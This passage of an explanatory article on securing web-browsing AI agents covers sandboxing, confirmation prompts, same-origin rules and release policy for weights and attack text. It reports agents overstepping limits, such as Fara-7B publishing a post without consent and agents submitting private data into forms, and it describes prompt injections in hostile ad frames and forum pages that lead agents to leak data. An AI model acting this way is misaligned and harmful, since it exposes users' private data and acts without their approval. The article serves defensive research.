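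| 4. List the sites it may open | Visits to hostile pages, and places to send stolen data | Open-ended searches no longer work |
| 5. Limit its actions | Unwanted purchases, messages and deletions, and endless loops | The agent hands back more tasks unfinished |
| 6. Require confirmation at critical points | Mistakes that are hard to undo | Interruptions, and somebody has to be available |
| 7. Keep logs | Damage that nobody notices or can explain | Storage, and another set of private data to protect |
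| 8. Provide a stop control | Harm that is already under way | Somebody has to watch |

A browser profile is the set of cookies, history and saved passwords that a browser keeps for one person. An agent added to someone's everyday browser gets the same access as that person to their bank, health records and social media, according to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). A new profile has no cookies, history or saved passwords, so it doesn't give the agent this access.

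If the user signs in by hand and then lets the agent continue, the agent can do nearly anything the account allows until the session ends, even if it never sees the password. For tasks that need an account, it is safer to create a separate one with few permissions, such as a mailbox that holds only the messages the task needs.

The list of allowed sites belongs in the browser or network settings, because text on a page can override a rule that exists only in the prompt. An allowed site can still contain hostile text. For example, the WASP injections described earlier were on copies of GitLab and Reddit, sites that many companies would allow.

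Limits on actions are harder to enforce for agents that work from screenshots. When Fara or MolmoWeb clicks, the harness receives only a pair of coordinates, which don't show whether the click is on "Next page" or "Place order". The harness has to look up the element at that position before allowing the click. A cruder option is to block the URLs of checkout and account pages.

Awadallah and colleagues recommend several of these steps for Fara-7B, including constant human monitoring, a sandbox and a list of allowed or blocked sites. They also advise against commercial or real-world use without further testing, and against any use where a wrong answer could harm someone's health, finances or legal position.

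### Confirmation at critical points

The Fara-7B report treats three kinds of action as critical: using personal information in a transaction, communicating on the user's behalf, and doing anything hard to reverse. To test whether the model stops before such actions, Awadallah and colleagues wrote 23 tasks for copies of well-known websites, where a mistaken purchase costs nothing. One task was to buy a gift from a shop called Omnizon.

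Fara-7B stopped in time in 19 of the 23 tasks. It marked an email as read in two of the other tasks, liked a post at the user's request in another, and published a post without the user's consent in the last.

Only the last of these is serious, but one in 23 is a high rate for publishing without permission. At that rate, a company that had the agent prepare 100 posts a day would see about four go out unapproved. The test is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.1% to 22%. The result may also make the agent look safer than it is. The test recorded where each run halted, so an agent that got stuck on the way to the checkout would count as having stopped in time. Getting stuck is less likely here because the team chose the tasks to test safety, not skill.

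Fara-7B learned to stop at critical points from runs in which a supervising model checked for them at every step. At a critical point, the software disabled every action except stopping, and the browsing model had to reason about why it was stopping. Fara-7B learned from that reasoning. The team kept these runs from crossing critical points, so it warns that Fara-7B may not behave as expected beyond them.

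Fara1.5 learned to ask. Awadallah and colleagues define three cases in which it should:

- The task needs personal information that the user hasn't given.
- The request is ambiguous or lacks a detail that the agent needs now.
- The next action is irreversible and the user hasn't approved it.

The model learned this behaviour from the training runs described earlier. The team discarded any run in which the teacher model failed to consult the simulated user in one of these cases. Form-filling and exchanges with the user make up 12.5% of the final training data. The article on Fara1.5 gives no figure comparable to 19 of 23, so anyone who relies on this behaviour should measure it.

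The new definition also leaves more to the model's judgement. Because earlier approval counts, Fara1.5 might treat "order more printer paper" as approval to buy whatever is in the basket.

A model that has misread a page or followed an injected instruction may not recognise a critical point. The harness therefore needs its own rule that blocks certain actions until the user approves them. The approval request should show the recipient and exact text of a message, or the product and total price of an order, because the user can't check an action if the request only says "Continue?"

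Such requests should also be rare. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore warnings, and that frequent permission prompts lead to less secure behaviour.

### Keeping one site's data from another

When someone has their bank open in one tab and an unknown website in another, the browser prevents the unknown site's code from reading the bank's page. This rule is the same-origin policy. The origin of a page $w$ is the combination of its scheme (such as http or https), its host name and its port number:

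$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w), \text{host}(w), \text{port}(w)).$$

A script on one page can read data from another page only if both pages have the same origin. Two product pages in the same shop usually have the same origin, but the http and https versions of one page do not.

The policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a user from copying an account number from one page and pasting it into another. A web agent can do the same, because it keeps the contents of a page it has read in its history and can type them into the next page.

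Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Their test pages contained frames, which display part of another site inside a page and often hold advertisements. They asked each agent to summarise pages, read other tabs and type into text boxes. They also told each agent to follow any instructions on a page, as a very simple stand-in for a prompt injection.

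| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Reads passwords hidden by dots | Typed text because the page said to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
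| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four agents can both read another site's frame and type into a page, so an attacker needs only a working injection to steal data. Suppose a private page displays a hostile advertisement in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarize the page. In the advertisement, the attacker has included an instruction to enter the summary into a form there. If the agent complies, the form sends the summary to the attacker. The same-origin policy would stop the advertisement's own code from reading the page.

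Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this theft on ChatGPT Atlas in both directions between the frame and the page around it. For the other three, they showed only that the theft would be possible if an injection succeeded. Their simple injection attempt failed on all three, and they weren't trying to develop better ones.

An agent can also mix data from different pages without an injection. When the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional person named Alice liked, it combined details from several pages it had visited earlier. In the same way, a phishing page could plant a false telephone number for a bank, and the agent might repeat it weeks later.

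The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. In a summary for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages.

### What carries over to self-hosted agents

The same weakness affects open-source harnesses. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, using OpenAI's models rather than open-weight ones. In each run, the agent handled private data, such as an airline booking, on one page. It then did a harmless task on another page, where an attacker had planted an instruction to reveal the data.

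The success rate depended on the type of page. With GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, hand-written instructions on imitation Reddit pages extracted the data in 3–42% of runs, depending on where the data came from. On imitation Google Forms the range was 81–100%, perhaps because a request for information looks normal on a form. Automatically improved instructions raised the Reddit range to 31–73%.

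Without an attacker, BrowserOS leaked nothing when it visited the two pages in turn. But when the private page was in a frame on the other page and the user asked for a written summary of everything, BrowserOS copied the private data across every time.

Fara and MolmoWeb are exposed in similar ways. A screenshot includes frames from other sites without marking where they came from. Details from a private page can also remain in Fara's text history after the agent moves to another site. The easiest protection is to end the run and clear the history between visits to a site with private data and a site where strangers can post.

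Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Wang and colleagues built a version called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and passes the labels on to any text the model writes from that content. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin and asks the user to approve any mismatch. In BrowserOS, violations fell to zero, running time rose by 2% to 6%, and success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

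The result of zero depends on users refusing the harmful transfers. Booking a trip can involve moving dates and names between several sites, so users may get many harmless requests and start approving every request, including harmful ones.

### Private information lost through forms

An agent can give away private data even if no page contains a malicious instruction. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a form requires information the user hasn't provided.

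Suppose a user wants to return a purchase and gives the agent the item's name, the date and the reason. The form also requires an order number. The agent is signed in to the user's account, so it searches the account pages. By the time it finds the number, its input also contains payment records and the names of family members. The form has optional boxes, with a note that extra details may prevent delays, and the agent fills in the boxes.

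The researchers built four such tasks on self-hosted sites with invented data: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical form. They used three harnesses and closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with ten runs per combination. The agents completed the task in 41.1% of runs, but only 10.3% of runs succeeded without unnecessary disclosure. That second figure was 83.3% when the agents had all the required information and an ordinary form.

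The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average score for how much the successful runs disclosed, not the share of runs that leaked something. For the user's own data, the score combines the share of sensitive categories disclosed with how sensitive they were, and it averaged 36.2%. For other people's data, the score is the share of their details that the agent submitted, and it averaged 38.6%.

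Again, one agent looked safer because it often failed to complete the tasks. Agent-E scored between 0% and about 11% for the user's own data on three of the tasks, but completed only 10% to 20% of its runs on each task. DoBrowser, an extension that works inside the user's existing browser session, scored 66% to 79% on every task except the job application.

Agents sometimes made up the missing detail instead of searching for it. In the job application, three models running in Browser Use invented an email address every time. This protects the user's privacy, but a real employer would have had no way to reply.

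Instructions to use only the authorised sources reduced disclosure but also lowered task success. On the travel task, the average score for the user's own data fell from 34.9% to 8.8%, and the success rate fell from 50% to about 32%.

A check just before submission worked better. A separate model compared each field with the user's summary document and emptied any optional field whose contents weren't in the document. In tests with three models, the score fell from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's own data and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's data, while the success rate stayed at 65%.

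An attacker who controls the form could get around this check by marking any field as required. The check never empties required fields, because the form would then fail. The test sites kept the sensitive fields optional, but GPT-5.4 still leaked some details by writing them into a required field about work experience.

Asking the user to approve the finished form helps less than one might expect. Cheong and colleagues point out that the form looks complete to the user, and that the private data is already in the model's input. If a company hosts the model, the data has already reached its servers, while a self-hosted model keeps the data on the user's own machine. It is better to supply everything the form is likely to require and keep the agent out of accounts it doesn't need.

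### Terms, blocks and identification

A site's terms of use can forbid automated access, and the site can close the account of a user who breaks them. Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should not visit. Following the file is voluntary, and companies disagree about whether it covers an agent that acts for one person. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Perplexity argues that its assistant works "just like a human assistant" and may therefore ignore the file.

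Sites can also block automated browsers. Anyone running an agent should treat a block as a refusal, stop the agent and tell the user. The site may offer an official API or give permission on request.

To set different rules for different agents, a site has to recognise them. Every browser sends a short description of itself, called the user-agent string, with each request. An agent can identify itself there, but any program can send any text, so the string doesn't prove which program sent it.

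A digital signature would be stronger evidence of who operates the agent. The operator signs each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature against the operator's public key. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests, has existed since 2024, but it is unclear how many websites check signatures from agents. A signature also doesn't show whether the user's purpose is honest.

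An agent's behaviour can reveal which model it uses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 1,050 tasks across Wikipedia and Amazon. A script recorded each agent's clicks, scrolling and key presses, and the time between them. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the model from this data.

The results are F1 scores, which are high only if the classifier finds most of a model's visits and rarely mistakes another model for it. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The open-weight UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached 92% on one set of shopping tasks. The test also included models from the Qwen3.5 family, from which Microsoft built Fara1.5.

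These scores apply within one harness. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both gave average scores of 74% to 81%. The classifier was also much worse at detecting when a visitor was not one of the models it was trained on.

The method has limited use for a website owner because it assumes that the site already knows the visitor is an agent, and it identifies the model but not the person responsible. A hostile site could use it to choose a prompt injection that works on that model.

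### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser has tested some of these rules in court. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

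Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon also alleged that Comet broke Amazon's terms of service and created privacy risks, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

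The main legal question was whether Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against unauthorised access to computers. A 2016 ruling seemed to favour Amazon. In it, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could withdraw another company's access even though users had given that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet from Amazon's store.

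The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when Comet carries out a task there, so Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under this law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

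Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint in the lower court. The complaint alleges that Perplexity made a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, so agents can still lose access whatever the courts decide about Comet.

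The August ruling is less reassuring for people who run their own agents, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user is also the obvious person for the site to take legal action against. Someone who continues after a site has told them to stop could be in a weaker position than Perplexity, though that would be a different case.

### Why self-hosted agents are harder to hold to the rules

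Amazon could write to Perplexity and seek one court order that would affect every Comet user. With Fara1.5, a website owner would have to find and persuade users one by one, because Microsoft can't recall the weights and each user decides what the user-agent string says and whether the agent respects robots.txt.

Signed identity also suits hosted agents better than self-hosted ones. A site could learn to recognise the keys of a few large companies. An individual can create a key, but a site learns little from a stranger's valid signature. If sites began to admit only known signers, honest people with self-hosted agents would lose access along with the abusers. A browser-hosting company could vouch for its customers, but those customers would give up some independence.

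People who host their own agents can still follow the rules voluntarily. They can read a site's terms before adding it to the allowed list, identify the agent truthfully, keep its request rate low and stop if the site's owner objects.

### Example: comparing prices and filling a basket

A user wants to find the cheapest of three online shops for a particular kettle and have the agent put one in the basket. The agent runs with these permissions:

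- It has a new browser profile, signed in to nothing, on a virtual machine with no shared folders.
- It can open only the three shops, whose terms the user has checked, and the outside servers that supply their images and scripts.
- The user gives it the kettle's exact model number, the quantity, a maximum price and a delivery postcode.
- It can search, open product pages, add to the basket, and type into the search, quantity and postcode boxes.
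- The harness blocks checkout pages, account pages and downloads, and it ends the run after 100 steps.
- The harness saves every screenshot and action, and the user can stop the run at any time.
- At the end, the user receives the price, delivery cost and seller from each shop, with screenshots.

The postcode is on the list because a shop may require one before showing the delivery cost, and an agent that isn't given one might make it up. The step limit leaves some room above the average of 32 actions that successful price comparisons took in the data Awadallah and colleagues generated for Fara-7B.

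The user makes the payment themselves because paying is a critical point, unlike filling a basket, which the user can undo. The basket exists only in the agent's browser profile, so to pay, the user can either stop the agent and take over its window, or open the product link in their own browser and add the kettle again. Using the link is safer because it keeps the card details out of the agent's profile.

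The most likely problem is an ordinary mistake. Fara-7B completed only 32.7% of WebTailBench's price comparisons and 49.0% of its two-item shopping lists. The agent might compare a used kettle with a new one, or leave out the delivery cost. The user can catch such errors more easily by checking the screenshots.

Some attacks don't require the agent to exceed its permissions. A false review could claim that the manufacturer has recalled the cheaper kettle, or a shop could add a warranty to the basket by default. The harness would allow the resulting clicks because adding products is part of the task. It can limit the loss by checking the basket total against the maximum price.

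One of the shops might also block the agent, in which case the agent should report that it compared only two shops. An attacker could steal little from this run beyond the postcode and the shopping request.

Signing the agent in and storing a card so that it could pay by itself would save the user perhaps a minute at the checkout, but the risks would be much greater. A wrong choice by the agent would then cost money, and the agent could disclose addresses and past orders from the account by entering them in a form.

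## Deciding which weights, data, code and attack material to release

A developer who publishes weights, a training dataset or a file of working prompt injections cannot take them back, whereas a company that hosts an agent can tighten its filters later. These items differ a lot in how useful they are to researchers and to misusers, so developers should decide on each one separately.

### What each item allows

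| Item | What another group can repeat | What a misuser gains | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The general method, but rarely the exact score | Ideas about what works | No |
| Weights | Runs of the same model on new tasks, or with a new judge | A working agent with no account to block, open to further training | No, because a newer version doesn't replace existing copies |
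| Harness | The agent's inputs, prompts and limits | Little, since many open harnesses exist | Partly, as fixes reach users who update |
| Evaluation code | The scoring rules, retries and judge prompt | Very little | Partly, but there is seldom a reason to |
| Training data | Training a similar model, and checking the data for test tasks | Material for teaching the same skills to a model that doesn't refuse, plus any private details in screenshots | No |
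| Data-generation pipeline | Collecting new data, if the teacher model is still available | A way to train an agent for chosen sites or tasks | Partly, since the provider of a closed teacher can cut off access |
| Run logs | Rescoring old runs and checking single verdicts | Private details, and any attack text the agent came across | No |
| Attack text | The same attack on the same model or a newer one | A working attack | No, though it loses value as users move to more resistant models |

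Releasing some items also releases others. Ai2's announcement of MolmoWeb notes that the model's evaluation harness is also its data-generation pipeline. The software runs an agent on a list of tasks and saves the trajectories, which someone can then score or train on. Withholding a data-generation pipeline while publishing evaluation code of this kind would achieve little.

Run logs can also reveal attack text. If an agent visits a page with a prompt injection, the log contains a screenshot or text copy of that page. If a team publishes the full logs of its security test, it also publishes the attacks it meant to keep private.

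### How Ai2 released MolmoWeb

On 24 March 2026, Ai2 published the weights of two MolmoWeb models, their training data, and tools for running and evaluating the models, and promised to release the training code later. It released that code on 10 April, along with the full evaluation harness, the data-generation pipeline, a tool for recording human demonstrations, and the browser-side code of its public demo. For the 17 days in between, outsiders could run the models and read the data but couldn't retrain MolmoWeb with Ai2's own code.

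The datasets also changed during that time, without an explanation in the April notice of what was different. If a paper names only MolmoWebMix as its training dataset, readers can't tell which version was used. A version number would solve this, ideally with a checksum, which is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file does.

MolmoWebMix has 278,500 trajectories from about 2,600 sites. Closed models from Google and OpenAI produced or checked much of the data, and Gupta and colleagues also used GPT-5 to write 3.8 million descriptions of page elements to teach the model where to click. The main teacher was a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Companies tend to withdraw previews, but the saved trajectories will still be usable if that happens. Anyone who trains on them should check Gemini's terms, since providers often restrict using outputs to build competing models.

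Releasing the saved synthetic trajectories matters because training on the human recordings alone gave much weaker results. In an experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, a model trained on 28,000 human trajectories scored 27.8% on WebVoyager, while one trained on 106,000 synthetic trajectories scored 67.8%. The comparison isn't fair to the human data, since there was much less of it. But if Ai2 had released only the pipeline and the human recordings, a team without access to the teacher would have lacked the data that contributed most to MolmoWeb's performance.

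Public data also lets outsiders check the scores. Gupta and colleagues included tasks in their dataset on sites that the benchmarks use. Anyone can search the dataset for tasks that closely match WebVoyager's and judge whether MolmoWeb was in effect trained on the test.

At the time, according to GeekWire, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and several key researchers were leaving for Microsoft, and Ai2's main funder was shifting its focus from training models to applying them. Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded, and it has since announced MolmoWeb 2. Still, such changes can end a hosted service, whereas people who have downloaded MolmoWeb can keep using it whatever happens to Ai2.

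### Fara: public weights, closed data

Microsoft kept Fara-7B's training trajectories private, so outsiders can't search them for benchmark tasks or retrain the model with part of the data removed.

Retraining would be useful for security research. For example, researchers could test whether training on form-filling makes an agent more likely to obey instructions on a page by training MolmoWeb with and without the form-filling examples, then attacking both versions. They can only compare the finished Fara-7B with the Qwen model it started from, so a difference could come from anything Microsoft did in between.

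For Fara1.5, Microsoft released the weights, a model card, usage guidance and the software for running the model. It also hosts the 9-billion-parameter version on its Foundry cloud service. In the announcement by Awadallah and colleagues, Microsoft doesn't offer the training data or the six synthetic sites.

A pipeline acts on real websites, so releasing one carries a risk that releasing a saved dataset doesn't. Awadallah and colleagues describe how their simulated user could have led the teacher model to open accounts, pay for things or send messages on other people's sites. They added a filter that checks each question the agent asks before the simulated user replies, and stops and discards the run if the question is about registering, logging in, paying, posting or a similar action. Anyone who publishes a pipeline should include a filter like this and switch it on by default. A careless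 user who removes it could do damage without meaning to.

### The case for releasing everything

Gupta and colleagues write that "agents for the open web should be built in the open". They argue that poor disclosure makes it hard to learn what drives an agent's performance. They say this problem is worse for agents than for other models because agents act on the open web, where people need to be able to audit them.

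The best argument for full release is that it lets researchers keep testing the same model. Many published attacks on web agents can no longer be repeated, partly because companies have retired the models. Because nobody can retire MolmoWeb, a researcher in 2030 will be able to attack the same weights, change one part of the same training data and measure the effect.

Ai2 also hopes that more people will take part in safety work. In its announcement, it lists unsettled questions, such as how agents should respect websites' terms and how to prevent irreversible actions, and says that "making the full system open allows more people to participate" in answering them. Participation so far has been less than one might hope. More than eight months after the release, MolmoWeb appears to have no published prompt-injection rate. Outside researchers can measure one because the system is open, but someone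 still has to fund and run the test.

Gupta and colleagues are largely right that research on how these agents are trained needs fully open training data and transparent pipelines. But they go too far when they say the science of these agents can't advance without this openness. Some of the most useful security findings, including WebTrap Farm's results on harnesses, came from tests that used mostly closed models.

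Releasing the weights also benefits users. Lù and Reddy note that the strongest closed models are expensive and send users' data to another company's servers. Open weights are enough to solve these problems, so this is an argument for releasing the weights, but not necessarily the data, code or attack material.

### The case for releasing weights with limits

Microsoft publishes the weights, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, tells users how to run it safely and withholds the training data. Awadallah and colleagues hope the release will enable "widespread adoption, reproducibility, and community research". Most users only want to run or adapt an agent, so they get nearly everything they need. Withholding the data means Microsoft doesn't give a ready-made dataset to someone who wants to teach the same skills to a model that never refuses.

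That barrier is now low, because MolmoWebMix is already public and a misuser wouldn't need much of it. In another of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a tenth of the data scored 63.2% on WebVoyager, compared with 68.5% for the full set and 44.5% for 1% of it. Lù and Reddy got more than half of their improvement on WebArena from 715 trajectories. Keeping the data closed also doesn't stop anyone from training the refusals out of the released weights.

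Privacy and copyright are better reasons to hold data back. Screenshots of live pages can include strangers' names, photographs and reviews, as well as copyrighted material. A developer can remove some of this before release but can't retrieve it afterwards. If cleaning the whole dataset would cost too much, a cleaned tenth would still be useful to most researchers.

Fara1.5's MIT licence allows almost any use, so Microsoft's safety recommendations are only advice. A stricter licence would give the developer grounds to sue someone who misused the model, but the developer would first have to identify that person. Chae and colleagues suggest releasing models with usage policies and rate limits, but a developer can enforce rate limits only on servers it controls.

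### The case for hosted access only

OpenAI explained the main worry in the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Once the weights were public, determined attackers could train them to bypass refusals, and OpenAI would be unable to add protections or withdraw access. (It released them anyway, after testing how dangerous such training could make them.)

Monitoring is particularly valuable for web agents because much web misuse consists of steps that look harmless individually, such as opening an account or sending a polite message. A thousand of these in an afternoon is abnormal, and a hosting company can see them all in its logs. Refusal training can't detect this pattern because each run starts with an empty history, so the model has no information about the others.

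The other big advantage of hosting an agent is that the company can update it for every customer at once if someone discovers a prompt injection that works on it. The developer of an open-weight agent can publish better weights, but people who don't install them stay exposed.

All of this depends on the company reviewing its logs and acting on them. Outside researchers also no longer have a fixed system to test, and customers have to share the pages they visit with the company.

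A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later. Microsoft announced Fara1.5 before it made the weights public on 22 July, though it hasn't presented the gap as a safety measure. A hosted period is most useful if the developer decides beforehand what would delay the release, such as a refusal rate below 90% on requests that were not in the model's training data. Otherwise the developer will probably release the weights on schedule, regardless of what it finds in the logs.

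### Marginal risk

It isn't enough to show that someone could misuse a released agent, because they could also misuse a script, a closed agent or an open model that is already available. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what these alternatives allow. If $H_1$ is the expected harm with the release and $H_0$ the expected harm without it, the marginal risk is

$$\Delta H = H_1 - H_0.$$

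Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate the risk added by an open model in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst names a specific threat, then asks how common it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

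Lù and Reddy's 9-billion-parameter agent is a convenient case because they tested it and the alternatives in the same way. If someone used it to post misleading comments and reviews, and these tasks were about as hard as WebArena's, the agent would complete 415 of every 1,000.

| What the person could use instead | Success on WebArena | Extra tasks completed with the new agent, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
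| The same 9B model without the new training | 31.0% | 105 |
| An untrained open model with 27B parameters | 41.5% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the closed teacher | 51.2% | −97 |

Releasing the smaller model gives no new ability to someone who can run the 27-billion-parameter model, but it lowers their costs because it needs about a third of the memory and fits on a good consumer graphics card. Someone limited to such a card can complete about 100 more tasks per 1,000 with it. Gemini 3 Pro is more capable than either model, but Google can refuse requests and close accounts.

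These figures don't measure refusals, because WebArena's tasks are harmless. If the training made the model less likely to refuse, the marginal risk would be higher than the table shows. Existing defences apply to every row. A forum's spam filter and posting limits, for example, work the same way whichever model wrote the comment.

It is less clear how much Fara1.5-9B added to what open models could already do on tasks inside an account. It did far better than Fara-7B on Microsoft's synthetic email site, but Fara-7B wasn't the best alternative. Fara1.5-9B should be compared with the strongest open models available at the time, and the Fara1.5 announcement gives no scores for them on that site. Microsoft could run this test in a few days, but outsiders would need Microsoft to share the site.

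Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can also miss the combined effect of many small improvements. The best Online-Mind2Web score for a small open agent rose from about 34% in late 2025 to 74% a year later. If ten developers had each contributed four points, each could have truthfully said that their release changed very little. Also comparing each new agent with a fixed baseline, such as the open agents of late 2025, would show the cumulative change.

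Developers should also count only the benefits that existing releases don't already provide. Another 9-billion-parameter agent with closed data and an average score adds little risk of misuse, but also little research value. MolmoWeb's dataset was a larger contribution because, according to Ai2, it included the largest public collection of examples of people carrying out tasks on the web.

### Official assessments and EU law

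The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, says that open weights help researchers and businesses, especially those with fewer resources. It also warns that developers can't recall released weights, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace outside a monitored service.

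In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, while leaving the release decision to developers. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 fit the monitoring approach, since they test particular models after release. These documents mainly cover large general models, so they give the developer of a small browsing agent only indirect guidance.

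The EU's AI Act is more specific. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but exempts open models from some of them. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

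A team that only adapts someone else's model may have no such duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the team becomes the provider of a new model if its training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If nobody can estimate the original figure, the limit for an ordinary model is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$.

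MolmoWeb's browser training shows how far below this a web agent can be. Gupta and colleagues trained for up to 50,000 steps with 128 examples each, or 6.4 million examples. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token. With 8 billion parameters and a generous 10,000 tokens per example, the total is

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (6.4 \times 10^6) \times 10^4 \approx 3 \times 10^{21},$$

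about a tenth of the limit. The team would probably not become a provider through this stage alone. Ai2 also developed Molmo 2, the model that MolmoWeb started from, so it would have to consider that model separately. A company that offers a finished agent to customers may have other duties under the Act, since the exemption covers only the model.

### How research papers justify release

Lù and Reddy write in their ethics statement that putting web skills into a small open model "lowers the barrier to deploying autonomous web agents", including for spam and scraping. They still plan to publish the weights, trajectories and code. They are sharing the trajectories partly so that others can check the judge, whose false positives they hadn't measured.

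They describe one precaution, which was to train and test only on self-hosted sites and dedicated test systems. This protected real websites during the research, but it offers no protection once other people have the model. They ask the community to develop safeguards before anyone uses such agents for real work, much as Ai2 does with MolmoWeb. The original developers are better placed than the community to start. Microsoft needed only 3,149 refusal examples for Fara-7B, so a small team could add some before release.

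Chae and colleagues, who built working copies of 149 websites, name large-scale scraping and account abuse as possible misuses. They add that the original sites' owners may object to being copied, so they recommend copying a site only with permission or starting from a template made for the purpose. Developers who follow this advice are also less likely to have to withdraw their benchmark later.

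NeurIPS asks authors how they have protected any release with a high risk of misuse. Ishmam and Marino answer that, to the best of their knowledge, TimeWarp "poses no such risks". That is reasonable for an imitation encyclopedia, news site and shop, but they also present a training method, in which people correct a plan once and a teacher model carries it out on every version of a site. Training on 757 trajectories collected this way raised Llama-3.1 8B's score on the benchmark from 0.7% to 27.0%. Lù and Reddy called their own, similar method dual-use. The skills that TimeWarp teaches are mostly searching and shopping, so the risk is probably small, but it isn't zero.

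Lugoloobi and colleagues give the most careful argument for open release. Their browsing traces can help a hostile site identify which model is visiting and choose an attack to match. They released the traces openly, arguing that restricting them would "impose friction on defensive research" while barely slowing an attacker, who could collect new traces.

Their own figures support this. Collecting the main set of traces took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for hosted models, and a classifier trained on a third of them was almost as good. Someone interested only in open-weight models would pay no fees. The published traces also work poorly against agents in a different harness, so many attackers would have to collect their own anyway.

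Releasing traces also helps defenders, who need them to retrain classifiers and check whether a defence still works, since defences can look better than they are. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure, the classifier's score on shopping tasks fell from 0.917 to 0.443, but it rose to 0.955 after retraining on the new behaviour. A defender who never retrained the classifier would have thought the procedure had solved the problem.

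It is therefore useful to estimate how much money and time a misuser would need to make each item themselves. If the answer is a few thousand dollars and a few days, keeping the item private mostly inconveniences honest people.

### Sharing attack text

By that test, there is hardly any reason to withhold some attack text. IterInject first succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on average, with its second version of an attack, so anyone who can run the model could find a similar attack within minutes. There is more reason to withhold an injection that took weeks of automated search and works on the most resistant models, because publishing it would save an attacker that effort.

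The age of the target matters less for open-weight models than for hosted ones. An attack on a hosted model can't harm its former users once the model is retired, but an attack on Fara-7B will work on every copy for as long as people run it, unless their harness stops it. This permanence also makes the attack valuable to researchers, who can repeat it exactly.

There are several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

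- **Harmless versions:** replace the harmful instruction with a harmless one, such as opening a photo gallery. Others can then test whether an agent obeys text on a page. The success rate may be higher than for the real attack, since the request looks less suspicious. This suits hand-written attacks better than optimised ones, where the wording around the instruction does much of the work and an attacker could reuse it.
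- **Developers first:** send the text privately to the model's developer and set a date for publication, as security researchers do with software flaws, often after 90 days. For open weights, the harness's maintainers should receive it too, because they may be able to block the attack without new weights.
- **Vetted access:** give the text to researchers who identify themselves, explain their purpose and agree not to pass it on. Somebody has to judge the applications, and students and independent researchers tend to lose out. One leak also ends the arrangement for good.
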